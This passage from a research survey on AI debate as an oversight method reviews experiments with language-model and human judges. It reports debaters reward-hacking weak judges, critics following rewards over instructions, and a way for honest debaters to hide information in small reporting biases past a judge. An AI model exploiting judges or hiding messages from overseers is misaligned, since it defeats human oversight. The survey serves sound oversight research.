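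Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because each debater then presents its strongest ones. The judge's error depends on the evidence left unused. For example, suppose Alice has one piece worth 8 to 1 in favour of A, and Bob has three pieces each worth 4 to 1 against it. After one turn each, the judge's odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A, but after three turns each, when all the evidence has been presented, they are 8 to 1 against. A short debate therefore favours a debater with a few striking facts over one with many moderate facts. If the debaters start with their strongest evidence, the judge can also calculate when the trailing side can no longer catch up, and stop early.

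Kovařík and Carey also suggest detecting unreliable debates by swapping the order in which the debaters speak. In their model, speaking second never hurts a debater and sometimes helps, and the debate's error is at least half the gap between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders. If swapping the order changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably unreliable. A small gap doesn't prove that the debate is reliable. In the example with Alice's one strong piece, the order makes no difference, but the judge is still wrong after each debater has had one turn.

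### What happens when models train to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against itself on assigned sides, and reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from such training. In 2026, several groups began studying whether debate also produces better answers, which matters more if developers will use the trained model without a debate.

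In the Gemini experiment described earlier, Kenton and colleagues found that without a critic, the weaker judge's scores kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With the critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. The peak was only about two points higher, 45 per cent of the way to the 77.3 per cent the model reached when trained directly on the correct answers. But staying near the peak may matter more than its height, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

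The theorem about free talk doesn't apply here, because the judge could check some of the mathematics. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems. To test a judge that could check less, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its responses to fifty words. This weakened judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one, and longest when the solver could also reply to the critic. With the weakened judge, a critic and a reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with the standard judge and a critic alone. Letting the solver reply had not helped with the standard judge.

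The debaters also followed their rewards over their instructions. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it more when the judge rejected them. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. In another test, they told the solver to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore this and solve the problems, apparently because correct solutions were easier to defend. Rewarding debaters for winning can therefore make them more or less honest, depending on whether honesty or dishonesty wins more often.

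Critics also had more trouble learning to convey the truth to a judge than learning to recognize it. The researchers used the correct answers to train two critics. One learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was right. The other, trained to bring the judge to the right verdict, improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck too closely to its first assessment.

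In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The model's solutions became more accurate than when it trained with the same judge but no critic. But in the longer form of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic gained from every rejection, deserved or not, and always spoke last. In both this experiment and the Gemini one, debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

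The solutions were able to improve while the verdicts got worse because training depends on which solutions earn more, not on how often the judge is right. Suppose 80 per cent of the solutions are correct, and the judge rejects 90 per cent of the correct ones and 98 per cent of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only about 28 per cent of the time, yet a correct solution is five times as likely to win as a wrong one. A debate can therefore be useful for training even if its verdicts are unreliable. Debate can also fail as a training method when the judge is accurate overall but makes errors that a solver can learn to trigger.

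The evidence from Wells's group is preliminary. The reported curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the critic made no clear difference to the solutions' accuracy, probably because that judge could already tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly.

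*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that took less compute. The experiment imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a coding question and keeping the one most likely to win. Choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them win more often but made them correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the solver reply raised accuracy further. Selecting the best critiques as well brought small gains that were not statistically significant. The test used only ten questions.

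### True claims that serve another purpose

Even when the judge can check the claims and reaches the right verdict, a debater may still influence what the judge believes about other matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often win with several sets of true arguments, and can choose which to present, how to frame them and in what order. For example, a debater defending a sound bridge design might win with calculations about the steel, or with true reports of another supplier's failures. Both lead to the right verdict, but the second also leaves the judge with a poor opinion of that supplier. The opponent has little reason to correct the impression, because doing so wouldn't change who wins.

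Holland and colleagues analyse this in an existing protocol in which one debater works through a long computation and reports the probability of each step's outcome. The other debater can challenge any report, which the judge then checks by sampling. Sampling is never exact, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. The tolerance depends on how far errors in single steps can change the final answer, and in a typical setting it is a sixth of a percentage point. A debater who knows that a step has a 50 per cent chance can therefore report 50.1 per cent and still win. By choosing whether to report slightly too high or too low, it can pass on information about something the judge never asked about. Each step carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

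As a partial remedy, they propose comparing reports over several consecutive steps, so that a persistent bias can be detected even if each report is within the tolerance. This gives the judge more work and stops only this kind of leakage.

The analysis measures how much extra information the transcript contains, not whether a human judge notices it or comes to believe something false. It therefore proves that debaters have some freedom in what they report even when their reports are honest and the verdict is correct, but not that they can use this freedom to mislead people. They probably have more freedom in ordinary language than in numerical reports, because a judge can enforce a margin of error on numbers but not on emphasis or order.

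## People given answers with and without the arguments

Researchers can show people one another's answers without letting them talk, which separates the effect of answers from the effect of arguments more cleanly than most experiments on language models do. The people in the experiments below mostly had no side to defend, and nobody rewarded them for spreading a false answer. The results therefore show the effect of sincere arguments, and a judge may gain less from debaters trained to win.

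### Puzzles with an answer that people can explain

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) ran the most direct test in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. They gave two puzzles to 226 psychology students in 12 groups of 11 to 25. In the first, students had to work out the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

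In the second puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that nobody can tell, because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married.

The students first worked alone for about five minutes, writing down an answer every minute. In six groups, students could then discuss the puzzle with the people in neighbouring seats. In the other six, they could look at their neighbours' answers but could not talk.

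On the Linda puzzle, discussion multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 every minute, while seeing answers without discussion multiplied them by only 1.02. If a fifth of a group started with the right answer, four minutes at those rates would raise the share to about 91 per cent with discussion and 21 per cent without. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, the odds grew by a factor of 2.5 a minute with discussion and 1.2 without. The groups that didn't discuss the puzzle had improved faster than 1.2 a minute while each student was still working alone, so there is no sign that seeing the answers helped.

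The right answer spread even from small minorities, such as 2 of 14 students in one group and 3 of 24 in another, although the most common confidence rating among students with the wrong answer was 10 out of 10. But somebody had to understand the puzzle first. In one group, nobody had the right answer at the start of the discussion or at the end.

Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, repeated the discussion condition with visitors to science festivals in 11 French towns, in groups of about 20 to 200. The share of right answers rose from 12 to 84 per cent on the Linda puzzle and from 41 to 91 per cent on the bat-and-ball puzzle. In the 13 groups that worked on these puzzles, a majority vote would have chosen the right answer in 2 groups before the discussion and in all 13 afterwards. By contrast, Choi and colleagues found that small language models usually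 did better by voting without discussion. The festival experiment had no silent groups, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the arguments.

Claidière's group also ran an online test using the puzzle about Linda. People answered, saw a single new piece of information and could then change their answer. The table covers those who first gave the usual wrong answer.

| What people saw | Share who switched to the right answer |
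|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants chose the right answer | 0% |
| The same, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| Only 5 of 50 chose the right answer, with an argument for each answer | 47% |
| The experimenters' statement of the right answer | 39% |
| The same statement, with an argument for it | 78% |

A large majority's answer persuaded nobody when it came without arguments. With arguments, people did slightly better when the majority was right than when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters, who obviously knew the answer, did persuade some people by stating it without an argument. Adding an argument doubled the effect and also helped people understand the answer. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer alone, 7 could then give a full and correct argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who accepted it with an argument.

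In a further experiment, each person who had switched to the right answer wrote an argument for the next participants to read. After eight rounds, these arguments persuaded people about as well as the first ones had. Many people who had read an incomplete argument wrote a complete one, so people were not just copying.

### Arguments compared with confidence

Someone who understands a puzzle may also sound more certain, so a group might be following the confidence and not the argument. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the two. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the bat and ball puzzle and two similar ones. After each puzzle, they read a printed argument by another student that contained no phrase such as "I guess" or "it's obvious". One argument for the right answer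 was that a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 differ by a dollar and add up to $1.10. Students with the wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

Online participants did much the same with the puzzle about Linda. Of the 166 who began with the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent switched after reading an argument for the right one, and none of the 19 who began with the right answer switched away from it. Confidence made little difference among those who began with the wrong answer. In the less confident half, 36 per cent switched, compared with 42 per cent in the more confident half.

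Trouche and colleagues tested whether the argument had persuaded people merely by sounding clever. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The answer now depends on whether Linda is married, which nobody can tell, so the old argument for "yes" no longer works. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted that argument.

The version closest to a short debate showed everyone an argument for each answer. Of the 55 people in the analysis, 50 were wrong at first, and 21 of them switched to the right answer. The other 5 kept their right answers. Accuracy rose from 9 to 47 per cent, about what tossing a coin between the two answers would have achieved. Many people kept the wrong answer after reading a short, valid argument against it.

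Live discussion did better. Trouche and colleagues had students solve the puzzle about Linda alone and then in groups of three to five, and the share of right answers rose from 22 to 63 per cent. In all 11 groups where at least one member had understood the puzzle beforehand, the group adopted that member's answer, even though in four of them the most confident member had started with a wrong answer. The researchers left out one group, which argued that a widowed person might be neither married nor unmarried. Of the 55 students who ended the discussion with the right answer, 31 could apply what they had learned to solve two new puzzles alone, one of which had "cannot be determined" as its right answer.

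Ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic problems. In 12 groups, some member had the right answer but was not the most confident, and 11 of those groups still chose the right answer. On a third problem, based on a classic puzzle about a man who repeatedly buys and sells the same horse, only 4 of 7 such groups did.

Confidence has more influence in some other experiments. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematics problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right chose that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Other research has found that people may not speak up when they alone have the right answer and are unsure of it.

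Trouche's group chose problems on which arguments should matter most. They also counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it, since someone who guessed correctly has no argument to offer. Their results therefore show that people can follow a good argument rather than a confident speaker, but not how often they do so in ordinary discussions.

### When confidence carries most of the information

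For some tasks, people can say little more than what they think they saw and how sure they are. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) studied such a task with seven groups of three students. Each student watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and judged whether a fair coin or one that favoured red had produced the colours. The students in a group saw separate sequences produced by the same coin. Each student recorded an answer and a confidence value, then the group discussed the question and made a joint decision.

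The groups chose the answer favoured by the disks in 76.2 per cent of cases. Applying the log-odds rule to the students' individual answers and confidence values, without any discussion, also gave 76.2 per cent, while a majority vote gave 66.7 per cent. The researchers had designed half of the sequences so that one confident student should outweigh two unsure ones, which favours the log-odds rule over a vote. With only 84 group decisions, the exact match between the groups and the log-odds rule is partly luck. But it makes sense that discussion added nothing here, because for an ideal observer, adding the three log-odds gives the same answer as counting all the disks together, as in Chu and Shen's example of independent sensor readings.

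In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of striped patches and asked which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If the partners disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. When the partners had similar ability, their joint decisions were more accurate than those of the better partner alone. This was true even when nobody told them whether their earlier decisions had been right.

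In another version, the partners learned only each other's choices, and a computer picked one of them at random to settle each disagreement. The experimenters told both partners the right answer every time, so they could learn which of them was more often right. These pairs did about as well as their better partner, so answers alone were of some use to people who could learn each other's records, but they did not produce the extra gain that came with talking.

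Bahrami and colleagues explain the gain with a model in which partners share how confident they are. If the partners' sensitivities to contrast are s₁ and s₂, the sensitivity of the pair is

(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Two partners with a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.2, the pair reaches only 0.85, so the better partner should decide alone. The model predicts that a pair will do worse than its better partner whenever the weaker partner is less than about 41 per cent as sensitive as the stronger. To test this, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display in some trials, and most pairs below that threshold did worse, as predicted.

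If partners could communicate both the contrast they perceived and how reliable that perception was, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), or 1.02 in the second example. A weak partner would then never make the pair less sensitive than its better member. In the experiment, pairs whose members differed greatly in ability did not reach this level. The researchers inferred what the partners shared from how well each formula fitted the results, not from recorded confidence ratings, so their account of what was shared is less certain than the gain itself.

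Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, got a similar gain without any conversation. People did the same visual task alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired their results and, for each trial, took the more confident partner's answer. Those answers were right 69.9 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for the better partner.

The same rule failed on questions that mislead most people. Koriat asked people which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger, and included many items chosen to mislead them.

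| Type of item | Better partner | More confident partner's answer | Less confident partner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Most people are wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

Koriat argues that people are more confident in answers that others would also give, whether or not those answers are right. For example, someone who is very sure of Norway's capital is probably right, but someone who is very sure of Australia's may well be thinking of Sydney. As with Philadelphia and Columbia, a judge can't tell from confidence values alone whether a question is like the one about Norway or the one about Australia.

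### Why the task matters

Most people get the puzzle about Linda wrong and are quite confident in their answers, so it resembles Koriat's misleading items. But a person who understands it can show the others why they are wrong. Psychologists call the answers to such puzzles demonstrable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) summarises four conditions for demonstrability from work by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic. It must have enough information to reach the answer. Members who can't find the answer must know enough to recognise it, and the member who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

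A brief flash of striped patches fails the second and third conditions. Nobody can look at the patches again, and the partner who saw them clearly cannot show the other that the contrast was higher in the second display, so it is reasonable for them to share their confidence. The Linda puzzle meets all four conditions if at least one person understands it, and a short argument can then overturn a confident majority.

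Estimates of facts fall between these cases. A group may be unable to prove how tall the Eiffel Tower is, but one member may know the height of another building and another may remember how many floors a visitor climbs. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, 5,180 people at a public event answered eight questions about such quantities alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them.

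The average of four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. When people answered again on their own, the crowd's average improved by less than 3 per cent on questions they had not discussed and by much more on questions they had discussed. Answering a second time therefore doesn't explain the gain.

However, this advantage appeared only with three or more groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five first estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion made the estimates less biased on average, but groups still erred in different directions. Averaging several groups cancels those errors, while averaging more first estimates leaves in place any bias that most people share. Someone who relies on a single discussion would not get the large gain.

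It is less clear whether arguments caused the improvement. The seven simple rules that failed to match the groups' accuracy included an average weighted by confidence, which suggests that people shared more than their estimates and how confident they were. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants gave their highest rating, 7.7 out of 10, to "we shared arguments and reasoned together" as a description of how they had reached agreement. But they also rated following whoever sounded most confident between 6.0 and 6.9. These ratings are people's own accounts of their discussions, and neither experiment included groups whose members could see one another's estimates but not talk.

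Mercier and Claidière also asked festival visitors to estimate facts. Discussing how many goals were scored in the 2010 World Cup cut the average person's error from 96 goals to 52. But the average of each group's answers was no more accurate than before, because people had mostly given up extreme guesses that already cancelled each other out. Almost everyone had guessed too low for the number of lifts in the Empire State Building. Discussion raised the guesses, and the average improved in all six groups.

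### Advice from one AI system

Someone who makes a decision with advice from an AI system is much like a judge with a single adviser. Many studies before 2020 reported that people decided better when the AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was far more accurate than the people, who could therefore improve just by agreeing with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time.

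Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence value. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in a review or a short written argument for a logic question. About 100 people took part in each condition.

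On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and the AI 84 per cent. People reached 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the highlighted words. Explanations brought no significant gain over confidence values on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so people became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. False explanations similarly swayed GPT-4o in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

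Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people did about 5 per cent better with an explanation than with the confidence value alone. Most people could spot those errors unaided, so the researchers suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely less on the AI.

The experiment also included a version closer to debate, in which people saw the case for the AI's second choice as well as its first. An early trial had suggested that this made people less likely to follow a wrong recommendation but also helped them less when the recommendation was right. A further version showed both cases only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

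The AI in this study was based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is very old by current standards, and got 65 per cent of the logic questions right. No automated method could then write reasonable arguments for those questions, so the researchers adapted correct explanations from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers themselves. Highlighted words also give a reader much less information than the arguments current models write. The logic questions are more relevant to debate, because people answering them read fluent arguments for both right and wrong answers, and the arguments for wrong answers misled them.

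### Explanations that a person can check

Fok and Weld, who both worked on that study, later proposed a reason for its result. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Highlighted words in a review indicate what influenced the AI, but a reader can agree that "the special effects wowed me" is praise without knowing whether the reviewer went on to condemn the film. By contrast, a highlighted sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm lets the reader verify where he was born.

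Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through and draws the path, which a person can trace in a few seconds. As with the factors of 8051, this check can confirm only one of the two answers. If the drawn path runs into a wall, there may still be another that works.

An AI that is usually wrong can still help people who can check its answers. Suppose an AI names the right category for an image only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone can accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. The AI can't lower their accuracy, because they reject every wrong answer it gives.

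Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only 3 of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw the AI's answers and confidence without explanations. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results were known. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, many of the unsuccessful cases involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which no explanation could have settled.

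An explanation can be useful in this way even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer. If the AI guessed that a maze had a solution and found the path afterwards, the path would be just as easy to check. Likewise, a debater's argument is just as easy to check if the debater picked it only because it was likely to win.

Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit has the shortest path from the start. The AI names an exit and draws the path to it. Fok and Weld expect the drawn path to help very little, because a person can confirm that it is valid but not that the paths to the other two exits are longer. They predict that drawing the shortest path to every exit would help. A debate could provide some of this comparison, because an opponent trying to defeat the AI's answer would have a reason to look for a shorter path to another exit and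 draw it. The judge could then compare the two paths.

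## Judges who cannot see the source text

A patient judge could find a shorter path through a maze without an opponent's help, but could not work out what happens in a story that only the debaters have read. From 2022 to 2024, researchers ran a series of experiments on debates about such stories. Most used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science fiction. The plots are invented, so general knowledge barely helps a judge who hasn't read them. Newer language models have long since overtaken the ones in these experiments, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments are still useful for working out which parts of a debate the judges learned from.

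### Short debates with the story at hand

In the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. The judges were 194 online workers. The researchers also hired 14 writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer received one of two possible answers, which was wrong about half the time, and wrote a short argument for it with one to three supporting passages from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if the answer was wrong. Judges saw either the story alone, the story and the passages chosen for both answers, or the story, the passages and the arguments.

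About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with the passages, and 71.7 per cent with the passages and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The passages helped even though half of them came from writers defending a wrong answer, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Some of the benefit may have come from easier navigation, because clicking on a passage took the judge to that place in the story. Judges were also somewhat more likely to choose an answer that came with more passages, whether or not it was right.

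In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments. One question was about an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer was that the ship's main concern is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer named bounty hunters instead of the master. Both writers quoted the ship's line that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that anyone who wants captives unharmed is probably a bounty hunter. A counter-argument then quoted the ship's statement that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The judge had seen the first line used to support both answers, but this second line fits only the right one.

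On average, though, the counter-arguments didn't help. The 16 judges in this experiment had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. When they saw the story and the passages, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, judges gave about five right answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

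### One debate, step by step

Michael and colleagues did not show the judge the story. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They chose questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. They left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could answer, so that a debater could not win with a single quotation.

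At the start of a debate, the judge reads the question and the two answers and states how likely each is to be right. The software has randomly assigned one answer to each debater. The debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can build on the other's. Each statement can contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlights exact quotations in yellow, so the judge knows those words are in the story. A panel beside the debate lists all the quotations in the order they appear in the story.

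The judge receives the two statements at the same time, because debaters defending the wrong answer tend to take longer and the delay could reveal which side is wrong. The judge can then ask questions, explain how the evidence looks so far, or tell a debater what still needs proof. The judge also states new probabilities, which the debaters can see, and either ends the debate or asks for another round. In later rounds the debaters write in turn.

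If the judge ends the debate with probability p on the right answer, after choosing to continue t times, the judge's score is

log₂ p − 0.05t.

The first term rewards judges for stating what they really believe. The second makes them stop when they expect to learn little from another round. Without it, a debate could go on until the judge had read most of the story. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer.

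Khan and colleagues used a similar procedure with language models as debaters. Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. Debaters put tags around their quotations, and the software replaced these with tags that marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

### Human debaters and human judges

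In Michael's experiment, judges were right 84 per cent of the time in debates between people and 74 per cent of the time in consultancy, in which a lone adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). But judges clearly learned a lot from the debates, because in 91 per cent of them the judge began between 45 and 55 per cent sure of either answer. The researchers estimated that flaws in the questions limited even a perfect judge to about 92.5 per cent.

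When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78 per cent of the time after debates and 80 per cent after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and it often repeated passages. It was also less able to deceive judges than humans were. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, more often than when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time.

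The debates look less helpful when judges are scored on their stated probabilities. A judge who said 50 per cent and stopped at once would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, and judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of these low scores. Overconfidence explains much of the rest, because a judge who is 99 per cent sure and wrong loses more points than five right verdicts at the same confidence would gain. Even when judges of human debates were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

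Many of the judges' mistakes looked avoidable. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. In 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had not presented important evidence from the story.

### More persuasive debaters

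Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. They selected the 21 human judges for careful explanations and for agreement with one another. Model judges read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, because they tended to favour one position.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
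|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

With debate, human judges were nearly as accurate as the estimate for people who had read the story. For model judges, debate closed only about 60 per cent of the gap between their accuracy without the story and their accuracy with the full text. Under consultancy, model judges scored close to 50 per cent, the score a judge would get by believing every consultant.

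The researchers also varied how persuasive the debaters were by changing the model, how many versions of each argument it wrote, and whether it revised its arguments after criticism. They measured persuasiveness by how often a debater won, which required no knowledge of the right answers. As debaters became more persuasive, they defended both right and wrong answers better, but they improved more with right ones, so model judges became more accurate. In consultancy, choosing the most persuasive of many arguments helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judges became less accurate. This fits the earlier comparison between GPT-4 and skilled human debaters, in which the more skilled speakers made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

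Picking the best of 16 arguments is a fairly weak way to make a debater persuasive, and training might find ways to win that selection would miss. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The model first learned from transcripts of the two earlier experiments, then debated copies of itself. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the debater's answer at the end of the debate. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts because the original sided with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

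Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge read speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who had not read each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. With debaters this small, the judge seems to have gained more from hearing evidence for both answers than from hearing each side rebut the other. Debate was still the only format that became more informative as the speakers got better at winning.

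### What the passages supplied

The researchers assigned the sides, so the debaters' own verdicts cannot explain any of these gains. Any improvement over the score of a judge who saw only the question and the two possible answers had to come from what the debaters said or quoted.

In the debates between people, judges saw on average roughly a long paragraph of quoted text, or 3.5 per cent of a story of about 28,000 characters. The debaters had read the whole story and could pick out the few lines that mattered. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate can beat consultancy in these experiments by bringing evidence from the passage to the judge.

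Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two human debaters did together, but their judges were right less often. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply that evidence. Michael's group suggests that an opponent can also make a claim more credible by failing to refute it, and that debaters therefore need fewer quotations than a consultant. In the theory of verifiable evidence, a judge learns from a debater's silence in much the same way.

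None of the experiments with a fully hidden story compared verified quotations alone with quotations and arguments together. The only direct comparison comes from the single-turn experiment. The passages helped and the arguments did not, but the judges could also look at the story. When the story is hidden, arguments may matter more, because the judge can't look up who the characters are or what happened before a quoted line.

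A quotation is unusually easy to verify. But in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), debaters argue about images the judge cannot see. They must describe the evidence in words, and the paper warns that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the image. Other knowledge doesn't fit into a few passages. An expert who has learned a complicated pattern from thousands of examples may be unable to point to any small set of them that would convince a judge.

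### When nothing is hidden

Hiding a text from the judge is an artificial way to make the judge ignorant, because an AI system that people struggle to supervise may have no hidden text and simply be better at reasoning. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore compared questions about hidden articles with questions on which the judge and the debaters had the same information. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets came with articles that only the debaters could read, five covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one combined text with images that everyone could see. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

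Debate did better than assigned consultancy on all nine sets. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped on questions with a hidden article, where the debaters had something to reveal. On the other questions, it gave judges who were somewhat weaker than the debaters a small advantage or none. More rounds, more persuasive arguments and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference.

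This could mean that the judges in the earlier experiments had gained almost entirely from access to the text. A debater who quotes a hidden story gives the judge information the judge cannot get any other way, whereas explaining a step in a calculation helps only if the judge can follow the explanation and could not have worked out the step alone. Another explanation, from Kenton's group, is that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models because developers train and test them mostly on answering questions directly. If so, training models to judge should increase the advantage of debate. Later experiments, in which a critic examines an answer that the judge can see, bear on this more directly.

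In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, one debater defended the answer the same model gave when asked the question directly, and the other opposed it. Judges of these debates were slightly less accurate than judges of open consultancy when the model had chosen the right answer, and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one.

Open debate can therefore lower the judge's overall accuracy even if it helps the judge catch more errors. If the first debater chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, as the open consultant did on questions about an article, the judge would have to gain more than seven percentage points of accuracy on the debater's wrong answers to make up for each point lost on its right ones. In training, catching wrong answers may still justify a loss of overall accuracy, because a judge who approves them teaches the model to repeat them.

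### Free-form debates and occasional checks

In most of these experiments the debaters could write whatever they liked, and the judge decided based on the whole exchange. Michael's group recommended this free-text format for future work, along with debates of no fixed length and a judge who can ask questions. Free text lets debaters raise whatever objection seems strongest, but the judge has to work out which claims matter. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study how far such debates can work as a method of oversight in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

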